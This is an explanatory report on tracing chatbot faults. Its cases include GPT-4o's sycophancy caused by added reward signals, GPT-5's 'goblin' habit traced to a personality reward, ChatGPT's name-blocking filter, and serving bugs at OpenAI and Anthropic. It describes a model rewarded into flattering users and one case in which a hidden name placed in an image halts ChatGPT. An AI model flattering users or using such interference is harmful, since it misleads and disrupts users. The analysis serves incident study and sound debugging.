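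In his first public admission, quoted by Fortune, Altman blamed "the last couple of GPT-4o updates". OpenAI's two written accounts cover only one update. If Altman was being precise, some of the flattery began before 24 April, and the version OpenAI restored may have had a milder form of the same fault. OpenAI describes that version only as more balanced.

#### The added reward signal

After training the base model on examples of ideal answers, OpenAI uses reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, and software scores them with a set of reward signals, then adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure things such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users, and OpenAI chooses how much weight each one gets.

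The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so their ratings probably made the model even more sycophantic.

An invented example shows how changes that look harmless one at a time can do this. Suppose the primary signal rates a candid answer 0.10 higher than a flattering one, and users' ratings put the flattering answer 0.30 ahead. If the ratings get a share *w* of the total weight and the primary signal gets the rest, the candid answer's lead is

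lead = 0.10 (1 − w) − 0.30 w = 0.10 − 0.40 w

With *w* at 0.2, the candid answer's lead shrinks to 0.02, but training still favours candour. Suppose a second, unrelated change reduces the lead by another 0.04. On its own, this change would leave a lead of 0.06. Together, the two changes turn the lead into −0.02, and training starts to favour flattery. The margin is small, but reinforcement learning applies it repeatedly.

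OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and says the changes "may have played a part". It doesn't report retraining the model without the new signal, which would have tested the explanation directly. It also says ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made the flattery worse in some cases, though it has no evidence that memory increases flattery in general.

Outsiders had looked for the cause in the system prompt, and MacStories' *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* pointed its readers to a change there that might have been responsible. People can sometimes get a chatbot to print its system prompt, as they did with Bing Chat, but they can't see the reward signals used to train it. OpenAI changed the prompt on the Sunday night to reduce the flattery, so at least one of that week's prompt changes was part of the fix.

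#### Why the update passed its tests

OpenAI tests many small adjustments separately, combines them into one model and then evaluates the result. The combined model went through these checks:

| Check | Result for the April update |
|---|---|
| Offline evaluations, which run the model on fixed sets of questions | Generally good, including those on behaviour |
| A/B test, which gives the new version to a small number of users and compares the results | Users seemed to like it |
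| Hand testing by staff who know how the model should behave | Some testers felt that it was slightly off |
| A specific test for sycophancy | None existed |

The Model Spec, OpenAI's published statement of how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy, and staff had discussed the risk of it in GPT-4o for some time. OpenAI also had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but had not made their work part of its pre-release checks. The safety tests that could stop a release dealt mainly with malicious users, and no test measured whether the model praised users too much.

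OpenAI's description reveals a weakness in the A/B test. The test's measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the company had just trained the model to improve. A good score therefore confirmed that the training had worked, but gave little evidence about whether the ratings were a good thing to train on.

The expert testers came closest to finding the fault. The internal team noticed something before any user did, but it had no measurement of the problem, and none of the testers explicitly named sycophancy. Some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI weighed their unease against the favourable numbers and released the model, which it now calls the wrong decision. This admission is probably accurate, since it makes the company look worse than a simple oversight would have.

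#### What OpenAI changed

The company's first explanation, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, mainly blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Willison had criticised it as "relatively thin". When the second appeared, he compared it, in a Willison (2025) link post, to a good report on a service outage. Between them, the two posts contain these commitments:

- OpenAI would add tests for sycophancy to the checks before each release.
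- Problems of behaviour, including personality, could block a release, even if the A/B results were good and the only evidence against the model was testers' judgement.
- Some updates would first go to volunteers who wanted to give feedback.
- OpenAI would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.
- Feedback would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.
- Users would be able to choose from several default personalities.

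Outsiders can check only some of these promises. They can see whether OpenAI announces an update, but not whether a tester's doubts have stopped one.

The last commitment carried a risk. MyJoyOnline's *OpenAI tells ChatGPT models to stop talking about goblins* mentions an Oxford Internet Institute study in which models trained to be warmer made more mistakes or were more likely to affirm a user's false beliefs. The "Nerdy" personality that OpenAI later offered had a less serious side effect.

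### Goblins and gremlins, November 2025 to March 2026

After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and the company began investigating the model's verbal tics. A safety researcher at OpenAI had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times and asked for both words to be included. The logs showed that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" 52%.

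According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), users first complained about ChatGPT's tone, a safety researcher at the company then suggested words to look for, and the company counted them in its logs. Some press reports shortened this sequence. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s ‘goblin’ problem* has the safety researcher raising the issue first. Some users may have noticed the words earlier. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports that a few had been remarking on the creatures for at least a year, and OpenAI says the habit may have started before GPT-5.1.

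The percentages measure growth from a starting level that OpenAI doesn't give. If "goblin" had appeared 4 times in every 10,000 replies, a rise of 175% would bring it to 11, and a user could easily never see one. The company didn't find the figures especially alarming at the time, and it doesn't report any attempt to trace the cause that month.

In March 2026, GPT-5.4 brought a much larger increase in words such as "goblin", which both users and OpenAI staff noticed. OpenAI found that the words were concentrated among users who had selected the Nerdy personality, which added a system prompt telling the model to be a playful and "unapologetically nerdy" mentor and to undercut pretension through playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin".

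Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". The word was therefore about 78 times as frequent per response in Nerdy as in the rest of ChatGPT ((66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5)). OpenAI argued that the word would have been spread more evenly if the model had simply picked up a fashion from the internet.

The prompt alone could explain some of this, since a model told to be playful will use more colourful metaphors. People who chose Nerdy may also have talked about fantasy games more than other users did. Production logs can't rule out either possibility.

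OpenAI therefore used Codex, its coding assistant, to search its training records and compare answers to the same task that did and did not contain "goblin" or "gremlin". Because the task was the same, users' interests could not explain a difference in score. One reward signal, which OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality, stood out. It scored the answers with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets that the company examined.

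A signal unaffected by the words would favour them in roughly half of the datasets, so 76.2% is a clear preference. The figure doesn't measure how large the advantage was, and nearly a quarter of the datasets showed none. Still, a modest preference can have a large effect if training applies it many times.

Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) attributes the high scores to human evaluators who liked the playful answers. OpenAI's post mentions only a reward signal and doesn't specify whether people or another program produced the scores.

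### How a reward for one personality reached the others

OpenAI had applied the Nerdy reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, so the reward explained why goblins were common under that prompt but not, at first, why other users saw them too. The company measured how often the words appeared during training and found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt.

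This is possible because all the personalities use the same model with different prompts. When training adjusts the model's parameters to make an answer more likely under the Nerdy prompt, it can also make similar answers more likely without that prompt.

In a much simplified model, the score of the word "goblin" is *a* for every personality, plus *b* when the Nerdy prompt is present. For a rare word, the probability is almost proportional to exp(score), so adding δ to the score multiplies the probability by about exp(δ).

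A reward under the Nerdy prompt favours a higher total, *a* + *b*. Because *a* and *b* contribute equally to the total, each training step moves both by the same amount. If both rise by 0.7, "goblin" becomes about four times as common in Nerdy answers (exp(1.4) ≈ 4.1) and twice as common in all other answers (exp(0.7) ≈ 2.0), even though nobody rewarded it there.

OpenAI found nearly equal proportional increases, which in this simplified model would mean that almost all of the change was in *a*. Equal proportional increases are also compatible with the word's extreme concentration in Nerdy. If its probability starts at 0.1% with the prompt and 0.001% without it, a fourfold increase in both gives 0.4% and 0.004%, so all users see the word more often, but Nerdy users still see it a hundred times as often as other users.

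Later training can strengthen the habit further. OpenAI reuses some of the model's own answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns to imitate good answers. The company describes a loop:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain the same unusual word.
3. The model uses that word more often in the answers it generates during training.
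4. Some of those answers become examples for supervised fine-tuning.
5. The model learns from the examples and uses the word still more.

If 2% of a model's answers contain "goblin", and those answers are twice as likely as others to become training examples, about 3.9% of the examples will contain the word. If the next model uses the word as often as its training examples do and the developer repeats the selection, the share rises to about 7.5%, and another round brings it to about 14%. In this example, the word can spread without anyone at the company intending or noticing it. OpenAI hasn't published the real rates, and the growth would slow or stop if the selection treated both kinds of answer alike.

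OpenAI searched the examples it had used to fine-tune GPT-5.5 and found many that contained "goblin" or "gremlin". It also found that the model overused "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon", but that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

The evidence for the spread is good, although OpenAI doesn't describe training a model without the Nerdy reward to see whether the goblins would still appear. The reward favoured the words, mentions rose in both conditions during training, and the fine-tuning examples contained them. The history of the released models supports the same conclusion. Mentions in GPT-5.4's replies dropped when OpenAI retired Nerdy in mid-March, as expected if that prompt brought out most of them. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy setting in ChatGPT, yet it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did outside Nerdy, so its habit can't have come from the prompt.

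### Why GPT-5.5 still had the habit

After finding the cause, OpenAI removed the reward signal that favoured the creatures and filtered training data containing the words. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then. Retiring Nerdy only removed a system prompt and could not change what the new model had learned.

OpenAI employees who tried GPT-5.5 in Codex immediately noticed that it kept mentioning goblins. The company added an instruction to the text that Codex sends with every request: "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals or creatures", unless they were clearly relevant to the user's question. This reduced the mentions in Codex but did not change the model itself.

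After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to treat personality problems as possible reasons to block a release. It released GPT-5.5 knowing about the goblin metaphors, which was reasonable because a stray metaphor is much less harmful than encouragement to starve. But if OpenAI had traced the words to the Nerdy reward in November, when it first counted them, it might have kept the habit out of GPT-5.5.

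Codex's instructions are in a public file, so outsiders soon found the ban on mentioning goblins. Willison (2026) quoted it on 28 April. The same day Ethan Mollick, a business-school professor who writes about AI, reasoned on social media that developers keep system prompts as short as possible, so the model would probably mention goblins a lot without the instruction. He was right about the model. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* reproduces his post.

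Wired also reported on the ban that Tuesday, and OpenAI published its explanation on Wednesday 29 April. Several outlets give other dates for the explanation, but OpenAI's page is dated 29 April. The investigation had clearly started long before. Whether OpenAI would have published its results without the attention is unknown.

Some people suspected a publicity stunt, particularly after Altman joked that GPT-6 would get "extra goblins". An OpenAI researcher denied it, according to MyJoyOnline. Users had been complaining about goblins for weeks before the instruction became news, which is better evidence against a stunt than the denial.

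### What users found out for themselves

Around 10 March 2026, the user pants2 posted *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?* on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. The user reported that ChatGPT had used "goblin" in almost every conversation since the update, and three times within four messages of a recent chat. One example was "this stuff turns into legal goblins fast". pants2 estimated that the word appeared in more than half of their conversations, and asked readers to search their own chat histories and report back.

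That was a sensible request, because a user with a saved history can count instead of relying on memory. But one person's count can't be generalized to all users. The writer of the post didn't say which personality they had chosen, and OpenAI's figures suggest that the setting made a very large difference.

The writer wondered what in the model's post-training, the stages after the base model, could have caused this, which was the right place to look. One reader thought "gremlin" was an efficient way to describe a complicated fault, since engineers use such metaphors. But a reader in *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?* who had been an engineer for 20 years couldn't remember ever hearing the word at work. Another reader suggested that OpenAI was using the word as a watermark, a hidden sign that a machine had written the text, and had made it too noticeable.

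Arena (also called LMArena), an outside organisation, measured the habit on a larger scale. Visitors to its website compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Arena published a chart of how often successive GPT models had used words such as "goblin", "gremlin" and "troll" in this traffic, which confirmed the increase. Arena doesn't add Codex's instruction, so its chart showed GPT-5.5 without the ban. According to Mint's *Why did OpenAI ban its Codex AI from talking about ‘goblins’*, this meant that the fault lay in the new models. Arena's records could not show which training signal was responsible.

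#### An experiment that pointed the wrong way

The most systematic test by an individual appears in *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, published shortly before OpenAI's explanation. Its author spent about an hour putting short questions to five GPT models through the API, ten times each. The first two asked for a creature beginning with G and for a favourite word beginning with "g" and ending with "n". The third asked what the model would like to discuss in a conversation about fantasy and adventure. Without a system prompt, "goblin" appeared in this many of the ten answers:

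| Model | Creature beginning with G | Favourite word | Fantasy conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5 | 8 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-5.5, the model that had caused the fuss, never mentioned goblins in the test. The author concluded that this was evidence against reward training as the cause, since it should have made goblins appear in the test too, and leaned slightly towards the idea that playing the part of a programmer sometimes brought them out. OpenAI's post then identified a reward as the cause, and the author added a note conceding the point to the blogger Scott Alexander, who had guessed that a few human raters loved goblin imagery and that some quirk of training had exaggerated their influence. Alexander was right about the kind of cause, though OpenAI attributes the goblins to the Nerdy signal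 and doesn't mention individual raters.

The experiment had careful counts and clearly stated limits, but it did not measure what users had noticed, which was goblins used as metaphors in answers about legal documents or faulty code. Asking a model to name a creature tests which word it picks from a short list. A model can prefer "giraffe" in that test and still call a bug a goblin.

The sample was also too small to reliably detect a rare event. If 1% of answers contained the word, it would appear in none of ten attempts about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90), and in none of a hundred attempts more than a third of the time. OpenAI and Arena could see the increase because they had huge numbers of ordinary conversations to count.

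A reader's comment under the same post came closer to the answer. The reader had asked ChatGPT for a wry sense of humour, and after they told GPT-5.5 that they liked its goblins, it mentioned goblins in every other reply. This fits with a habit that began because the model was rewarded for playfulness, although the compliment alone could have encouraged it.

#### Who supplied which evidence

| Evidence | GPT-4o update | Goblins and gremlins |
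|---|---|---|
| First sign of a problem | Expert testers, who felt that the model was off | Users, who found GPT-5.1 overfamiliar |
| Clear examples | Users and reporters | An OpenAI safety researcher, then many users |
| How often it happened | Nobody has published a rate | OpenAI, from its logs; Arena, from its own traffic |
| Which setting it came from | Nothing published | OpenAI |
| Cause | OpenAI, as an early assessment | OpenAI, from its training records |
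| Fix | OpenAI: a new system prompt, then the previous model | OpenAI: no Nerdy setting, no creature reward, filtered data and an instruction in Codex |

In November 2025, users complained vaguely about ChatGPT's tone. Nobody could have found the Nerdy reward from that complaint alone, but it started the investigation in which OpenAI first counted the words. In April 2025, OpenAI's own testers had only a vague impression of the problem, and the company did not act on it until it had clear examples from users and the results of its own monitoring of the released model.

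## Blocked names, serving faults and false alarms

The flattery that OpenAI rolled back in April 2025 and the goblins of GPT-5.5 were both habits the models had learned. A chatbot can also misbehave when the model is sound, because a filter cuts off its answers or the machines that run it make errors. Sometimes nothing is wrong, and a user has received a bad answer by chance. A few simple tests can often separate these causes.

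### The names ChatGPT would not print

On 26 November 2024 someone asked on Reddit why ChatGPT broke on the name "David Mayer", according to Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024). Many others tried it over the following weekend. The Wall Street Journal's *The Mystery of Why ChatGPT Couldn’t Say the Name ‘David Mayer’* (2024) reports that ChatGPT started to answer them, stopped partway, erased its text and showed the message "I'm unable to produce a response." Entrepreneur found that the user could not continue the conversation, and that asking for a new answer produced the error again.

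According to 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'*, ChatGPT also failed when users tried to get round the block by spelling the name backwards and asking it to read the letters from right to left. Futurism's *Blame John Mayer* mentions a user who changed their own name to David Mayer in ChatGPT, which then would not acknowledge the name. Users and reporters found five more names with the same effect: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza.

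404 Media counted five threads about the name on Reddit's conspiracy forum, where many people thought it referred to David Mayer de Rothschild, of the banking family. But ChatGPT answered questions about "David de Rothschild", and he told The Guardian that he had not asked OpenAI to remove his name. Others thought the name referred to a theatre historian whom watch lists had confused with a Chechen terrorist who used it as an alias.

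Another theory linked the blocks to The New York Times's copyright lawsuit against OpenAI, which cites work by both Turley and Zittrain. 404 Media entered the names of other writers cited in the lawsuit and got no errors, and Ars Technica got the same result. Ars Technica also tried the name of Mark Walters, who had sued OpenAI for defamation. ChatGPT printed it, so suing the company was not enough to get a person's name blocked.

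#### How the cut-off answers pointed to a filter

Nobody outside OpenAI could see the program that stopped the answers, but the pattern of failures left few other explanations:

| What users saw | What it implies |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT erased text that it had already shown | A model only adds tokens, so another program removed them |
| The same error came back at every attempt | The cause was a fixed rule, since a model's wording usually varies |
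| Asking for the name backwards also failed | The rule applied to ChatGPT's answer, not only to the user's text |
| The API and the Playground handled the names normally | The rule belonged to the ChatGPT product, not to the model |
| "David de Rothschild" worked | The rule looked for particular strings, not for a person |

The API comparison is the most informative because it tests the model without the chat product. ChatGPT may have been running a slightly different version of the model, but that would hardly explain a fixed error message. A glitch token is also an unlikely cause, because "David" and "Mayer" appear many times in any model's training data, and a glitch token usually makes a model print something else in its place.

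On 1 December, before OpenAI had commented, Georg Zoeller's *The Curious Case of David Mayer, the man ChatGPT cannot name* (2024) attributed the block to a shortcut OpenAI had taken to comply with regulations.

OpenAI first said only that ChatGPT might withhold some information about people to protect their privacy. On 3 December it told The Guardian that one of its tools had mistakenly flagged "David Mayer", and by then the name worked again. This confirmed that OpenAI had a tool for blocking names, but explained only one of the blocked names. CCM's *Why Do Some Names Cause ChatGPT to Crash?* (2024) wrongly applied the explanation to the whole list, although the other names were still blocked.

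#### Why those names

The evidence for why a name was blocked is strongest for Brian Hood, an Australian mayor. ChatGPT had falsely claimed that he went to prison for bribery, when he was the whistleblower in the case. He threatened to sue, and Ars Technica reports that OpenAI settled in April 2023 by agreeing to filter out the false statements. ChatGPT had also invented a sexual harassment accusation against Turley, a law professor. Scorza, an Italian data protection expert, had explained online how people could use Europe's "right to be forgotten" to ask OpenAI to delete data about them from ChatGPT.

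Nobody has found a similar reason for Faber or for Zittrain, a Harvard law professor who says he never complained. A Berkman Klein Center (2024) notice of his article in The Atlantic quotes him comparing the error to Microsoft Windows' "blue screen of death".

Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* objected that Ars Technica claimed to know the reasons for the blocked names but had only speculated about them. Benj Edwards, who wrote the Ars Technica article, replied in Techdirt's comments that the filter began with Hood's settlement, and that OpenAI read his articles and had not disputed this. OpenAI's silence is weak confirmation, particularly on a legal matter. Edwards had good evidence that the filter existed and that Hood was on the list, but the reasons for the other names remain guesses.

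Both publications knew about the block on Hood's name long before November 2024. Ars Technica came across it in mid-2023 while writing about his case, and a Techdirt commenter mentioned it several times around then. Techdirt's writer meant to cover it but never did. Name blocking attracted wide attention only when it affected a name that many people share.

OpenAI had built the filter but apparently didn't know it was catching a name by mistake. It took a week of public puzzlement to get the error corrected.

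The filter also gave outsiders a way to interfere with other people's conversations. Riley Goodside, who had publicised prompt injection in 2022, put the name "David Mayer" in faint type in a picture of a maths problem. ChatGPT stopped when it read the picture, and a user who hadn't noticed the name wouldn't have known why. Ars Technica pointed out that a website could keep ChatGPT from processing its pages by including one of the names.

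### ChatGPT's gibberish of February 2024

On 20 February 2024, ChatGPT users posted screenshots of nonsensical answers, Gizmodo reported. Inquirer's *ChatGPT cranks out gibberish for hours* (2024) describes invented words and incomplete sentences. In the first entry on its status page for the incident, *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024), OpenAI wrote at 23:40 UTC that it was investigating reports. Seven minutes later it wrote that it had identified the issue, and it declared ChatGPT normal at 07:14 the next morning.

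A change meant to improve the service caused the fault by introducing a bug into the step where the model picks the number of the next token. In OpenAI's more technical description, inference kernels (the small programs that do a model's arithmetic on graphics chips) gave wrong results in certain chip configurations. The model's parameters were unchanged.

A small error at this step can ruin a whole answer because each token the model produces becomes part of the input for the next one. If each token has a 2% chance of being wrong, a 100-token answer has only a 13% chance of containing no mistakes (0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13).

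The screenshots were enough to show that there was a fault, but not what caused it. Ordinary random variation would not produce pages of invented words for many people on the same evening.

### Three bugs in Claude, August and September 2025

Anthropic had a much harder fault to find, because most of the answers it spoiled still made sense. Users began complaining in early August 2025 that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic opened an investigation in late August, and on 17 September it published Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025). The investigation found three separate bugs in the systems that run the models:

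| Bug | Dates | Requests affected | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | From 5 August; fix began on 4 September | Sonnet 4: 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August | Worse answers |
| Corrupted output | 25 August to 2 September | Opus 4 and 4.1 until 28 August, Sonnet 4 until 2 September; no share published | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, obvious errors in code |
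| Faulty selection of tokens | From 25 or 26 August; removed on 4 September, and on 12 September for Opus 3 | Haiku 3.5 confirmed, Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 possible; no share published | The most likely token sometimes missing |

The first bug sent ordinary requests to servers that Anthropic was preparing for a new million-token context window (the context window is the amount of text a model can take in at once). On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests among its servers made this much more common. The bug affected few requests made through other companies' services. The share of requests affected peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's.

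About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in this period had at least one message go to the wrong server. That is consistent with a low rate per message, since at 0.8% someone who sends 45 messages has a 30% chance of having at least one misrouted (1 − 0.992⁴⁵ ≈ 0.30). But the messages weren't independent, because once the wrong server had answered a user, it tended to handle the follow-up messages too. As a result, some people had a long run of poor answers while others noticed nothing.

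#### How the most likely token disappeared

The third bug's history goes back to December 2024. To choose a token, Claude's software keeps the most likely candidates until their probabilities add up to a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999, and draws from those. That month, Anthropic's engineers noticed that the software sometimes dropped the most likely token on Google's TPU chips when the temperature was 0, and they added a workaround.

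This happened because different parts of the calculation used different precision. As an invented example, suppose the top token has a probability of 0.3010, which the models' 16-bit format rounds to about 0.3008. If one part of the program finds the maximum, 0.3010, in 32 bits and another keeps only tokens whose 16-bit probability is at least that high, the program discards the top token.

In August 2025 Anthropic corrected the precision problem and removed the workaround, which no longer seemed necessary. But the workaround had been hiding a second bug. For speed, the software used an approximate method to find the most likely tokens, and this method returned completely wrong results for some combinations of settings. Whether it failed could depend on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on.

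The same prompt could therefore work once and fail the next time. The SERI-MATS fellows got varying answers at temperature 0, a similar but less serious problem. Anthropic later switched to the exact method.

#### Why Anthropic's tests missed it

Before a change goes live, Anthropic runs benchmarks and safety evaluations, has engineers try the model, and releases the change to a small group first. These checks did not catch the bugs. According to Anthropic, one reason is that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a wrong token may not lead to a wrong final answer.

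A rough calculation suggests another reason. Take a benchmark of 500 questions on which the model normally scores 80%, and suppose that half of the requests sent to the wrong server go from a right answer to a wrong one. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the score falls by 0.4 percentage points, which is less than the 1.8 points or so that it varies by chance from one run to the next. If 16% are misrouted, the score falls by 8 points, which would be visible only if the benchmark ran on the same servers as customers' requests and during the bad hours. Anthropic has since promised to run quality tests continuously on its production systems.

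Users' reports were too confusing to fill the gap. Complaints in early August looked like the usual negative feedback. After 25 August, three bugs produced different symptoms on different models at different rates, so the complaints seemed to describe a random decline with no single cause. Reports rose sharply on 29 August, but the engineers did not connect them with a routine change that day to how requests were distributed.

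Anthropic's privacy rules also slowed the work, because they limit when engineers can read conversations, especially those that users haven't submitted as feedback. Complaints on social media rarely include the conversations that prompted them. Still, Anthropic's status log, *Model output quality* (2025), credits "detailed community reports" with helping to identify and isolate the bugs.

Anthropic also states that it never lowers quality because of demand, time of day or server load, as many users had suspected it did, but outsiders can't check this. The rest of the account is easier to believe because it is specific, embarrassing to the company and consistent with what users described.

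### Complaints about coding tools

OpenAI faced similar complaints about Codex after it launched a new model for the tool on 15 September 2025. Several posters in *Codex is rapidly degrading*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, wrote that the tool hung or had become nearly unusable, but didn't say what task they had tried or how often it failed. One asked whether there was an outage. Engineers can do little with such posts because they don't show whether the connection stalled or the model got worse.

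On 31 October, OpenAI's *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (2025) reported that a team working full-time on the complaints had found no single large fault. It had found several small ones:

- Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and OpenAI removed it.
- When a conversation gets too long, Codex replaces it with a summary. Accuracy dropped with each summary, and a growing share of sessions used them.
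- A bug in the software that holds the model's output to a required format could make it switch languages mid-sentence. This affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

The language bug looked much like the stray Thai and Chinese characters in Claude's answers but had a different cause. The summaries also show that a product can seem to get worse when people change how they use it. OpenAI noticed that users were connecting more and more external tools to Codex, and the company's tests favoured simple setups and short conversations.

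The team missed at least one fault. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine* (January 2026), the outside programmer johnzfitch traced a slowdown to a security routine that had been in released versions of Codex since 1 October 2025. The routine deleted settings that tell programs where to find their software libraries. Programs that Codex started could therefore fail to find a fast mathematical library and silently use a slow one.

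johnzfitch wrote a short test that displayed the missing settings and timed the same calculation with and without them. It took about 2.71 seconds without the settings and 0.239 seconds with them, more than eleven times faster. The report went to OpenAI on 8 January, and the fix went into the code the next day. This is johnzfitch's own account, but it quotes release notes in which OpenAI thanks the programmer by name. It doesn't establish how many of the autumn's complaints came from this fault, which made programs slow rather than making the model's answers worse. Codex's code is public, so johnzfitch could also identify the change that caused the problem, which nobody could have done for a bug in Claude's servers.

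Anthropic published a second account in April 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints to three changes in Claude Code:

| Change | Period in 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Faster answers that users found less intelligent |
| Old reasoning deleted after an hour's pause, to save time | 26 March to 10 April | A bug repeated the deletion at every later turn, so Claude forgot why it had done things |
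| Instruction to keep answers short | 16 to 20 April | A 3% drop on one of the tests run afterwards |

Anthropic's tests again did not reproduce the reported problems at first. Many of its staff were not using the public version of Claude Code, and two unrelated experiments hid the deletion bug from the company. Anthropic says it was eventually able to find the faults because people sent feedback or posted "specific, reproducible examples".

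Anthropic stated that it never intentionally degrades its models, but it did deliberately lower the default effort, a change it announced in the product and later called the wrong trade-off. The models themselves had not changed, and the API was unaffected. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, also wrote that the complaints were justified but the models were not to blame. A user could have tested this at the time by giving Claude the same task through the API at high effort.

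### Claims that failed or that nobody could check

#### Was GPT-4 lazy in December?

Late in 2023, many users complained that GPT-4 had become lazy and, for example, would write part of a program and tell them to finish it. In early December, OpenAI acknowledged the complaints and said it had not updated the model since 11 November. Some users then proposed that GPT-4 had learned from its training text that people do less work in December. People could test this idea because ChatGPT's system prompt includes the date.

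Rob Lynch, a developer, gave GPT-4 Turbo the same programming task through the API with two system prompts, one giving the date as May and the other as December. He collected 477 answers for each prompt. The May answers averaged 4,298 characters and the December answers 4,086, a difference that chance would produce less than once in a million trials. Ian Arawjo, a researcher, repeated the test with 80 answers for each month and found no significant difference.

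The failed replication is weaker evidence against the effect than it seems. Lynch's figures imply that answer length had a standard deviation of about 630 characters. If the 212-character difference was real, a test with 80 answers for each month would detect it only a little more than half the time.

A larger weakness of Lynch's result is that he compared only two months, when he would have needed to test all twelve. Small changes to a prompt often change the length of the answers, so the two months might have differed for reasons unrelated to holidays. The 5% effect was also far too small to explain why GPT-4 left programs unfinished. The complaints probably still had some basis, since OpenAI released a version in January 2024 that it said was meant to reduce laziness.

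#### Changed behaviour and lost ability

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The first version, from July 2023, reported that GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers had fallen from 97.6% to 2.4%, and the share of its programs that ran without changes from 52% to 10%. Many readers took this as proof that GPT-4 had become worse.

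Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, replied that the paper had confused behaviour with capability. All the numbers in the test were prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would score 100% and one that always answered "composite" would score 0%, though neither could tell the two apart. They found that the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". The June version had also started to put formatting marks around the programs it wrote, and the programming test counted these marks as errors.

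The critics were right that the original figures could not measure a loss of ability. But when Chen and his co-authors later added composite numbers to the test, they still reported a fall from 84% for the March version to 51% for the June version, which is about what guessing would give. The revised figures suggest that the March version had some real ability when prompted to reason step by step. Chen and his co-authors attributed part of the fall to the June version being less likely to follow that request.

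Changes in behaviour matter too, and Chen and his co-authors had evidence of this from the start. Software that passed GPT-4's code directly to another program would have stopped working in June, however good the code was.

#### A medical term in October 2026

AndroidInsider.ru's *Нашли слово, которое ломает ChatGPT на Android. Я проверил* (2026) covers a report by an X user who said she had asked ChatGPT to translate a sentence into Serbian while at a doctor's appointment. The sentence contained the Russian word "полупозвонок" (hemivertebra, a type of malformed vertebra). She said ChatGPT "hissed" at her for three screens instead of translating it. The post spread quickly.

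Herman Vologzhanin, the journalist who wrote the article, tried a phrase containing the word on his phone and got a normal translation. He suggested a glitch token or a temporary fault at OpenAI as possible causes, and found no comment from the company. He noted that answers vary, that users may have different versions of the model, and that OpenAI might already have fixed the problem. He concluded that one post doesn't prove the word breaks ChatGPT for everyone.

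His test proves little either, because a single attempt would almost certainly miss a rare fault, and he may not have used her full sentence. A glitch token seems unlikely, because it should fail on most attempts, and a tokenizer would probably split a rare Russian word into several common pieces. A brief serving fault fits the description better, but nobody could confirm one from a screenshot.

### What a sound outside report contains

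These cases suggest four things to look for in a report: the exact input, the version of the model or product, repeated trials, and a control. The reports differ widely in how many of these they supplied:

| Report | Exact input | Version | Trials | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked names (404 Media, Ars Technica) | Yes | ChatGPT and the API, with no model version | Same error each time | Names of other writers |
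| Slow Codex (johnzfitch) | Yes, a short test | Yes | Timed runs | The same calculation with the settings restored |
| December laziness (Lynch) | Yes | GPT-4 Turbo | 477 for each month | One other month |
| Prime numbers (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, first version) | Yes | Yes, dated | 500 numbers | The earlier model, but no composite numbers |
| Medical term (the user of X) | The word | No | One | None |

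An exact input has to include everything the model received. On a chat page, that includes earlier messages, saved memories, a chosen personality and custom instructions as well as the last message. Starting a new conversation with these features turned off removes most of this extra input. With glitch tokens, even a space or a quotation mark can determine whether the fault appears.

The version should include the date, the time and the route (the chat page, the API or a particular release of a tool). The time was essential for Claude because the share of misrouted requests rose from 0.8% to 16% within a month.

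How many trials are enough depends on how rare the fault is. To have a 95% chance of seeing a fault at least once, a tester needs about 3/*r* attempts, where *r* is the share of attempts that fail:

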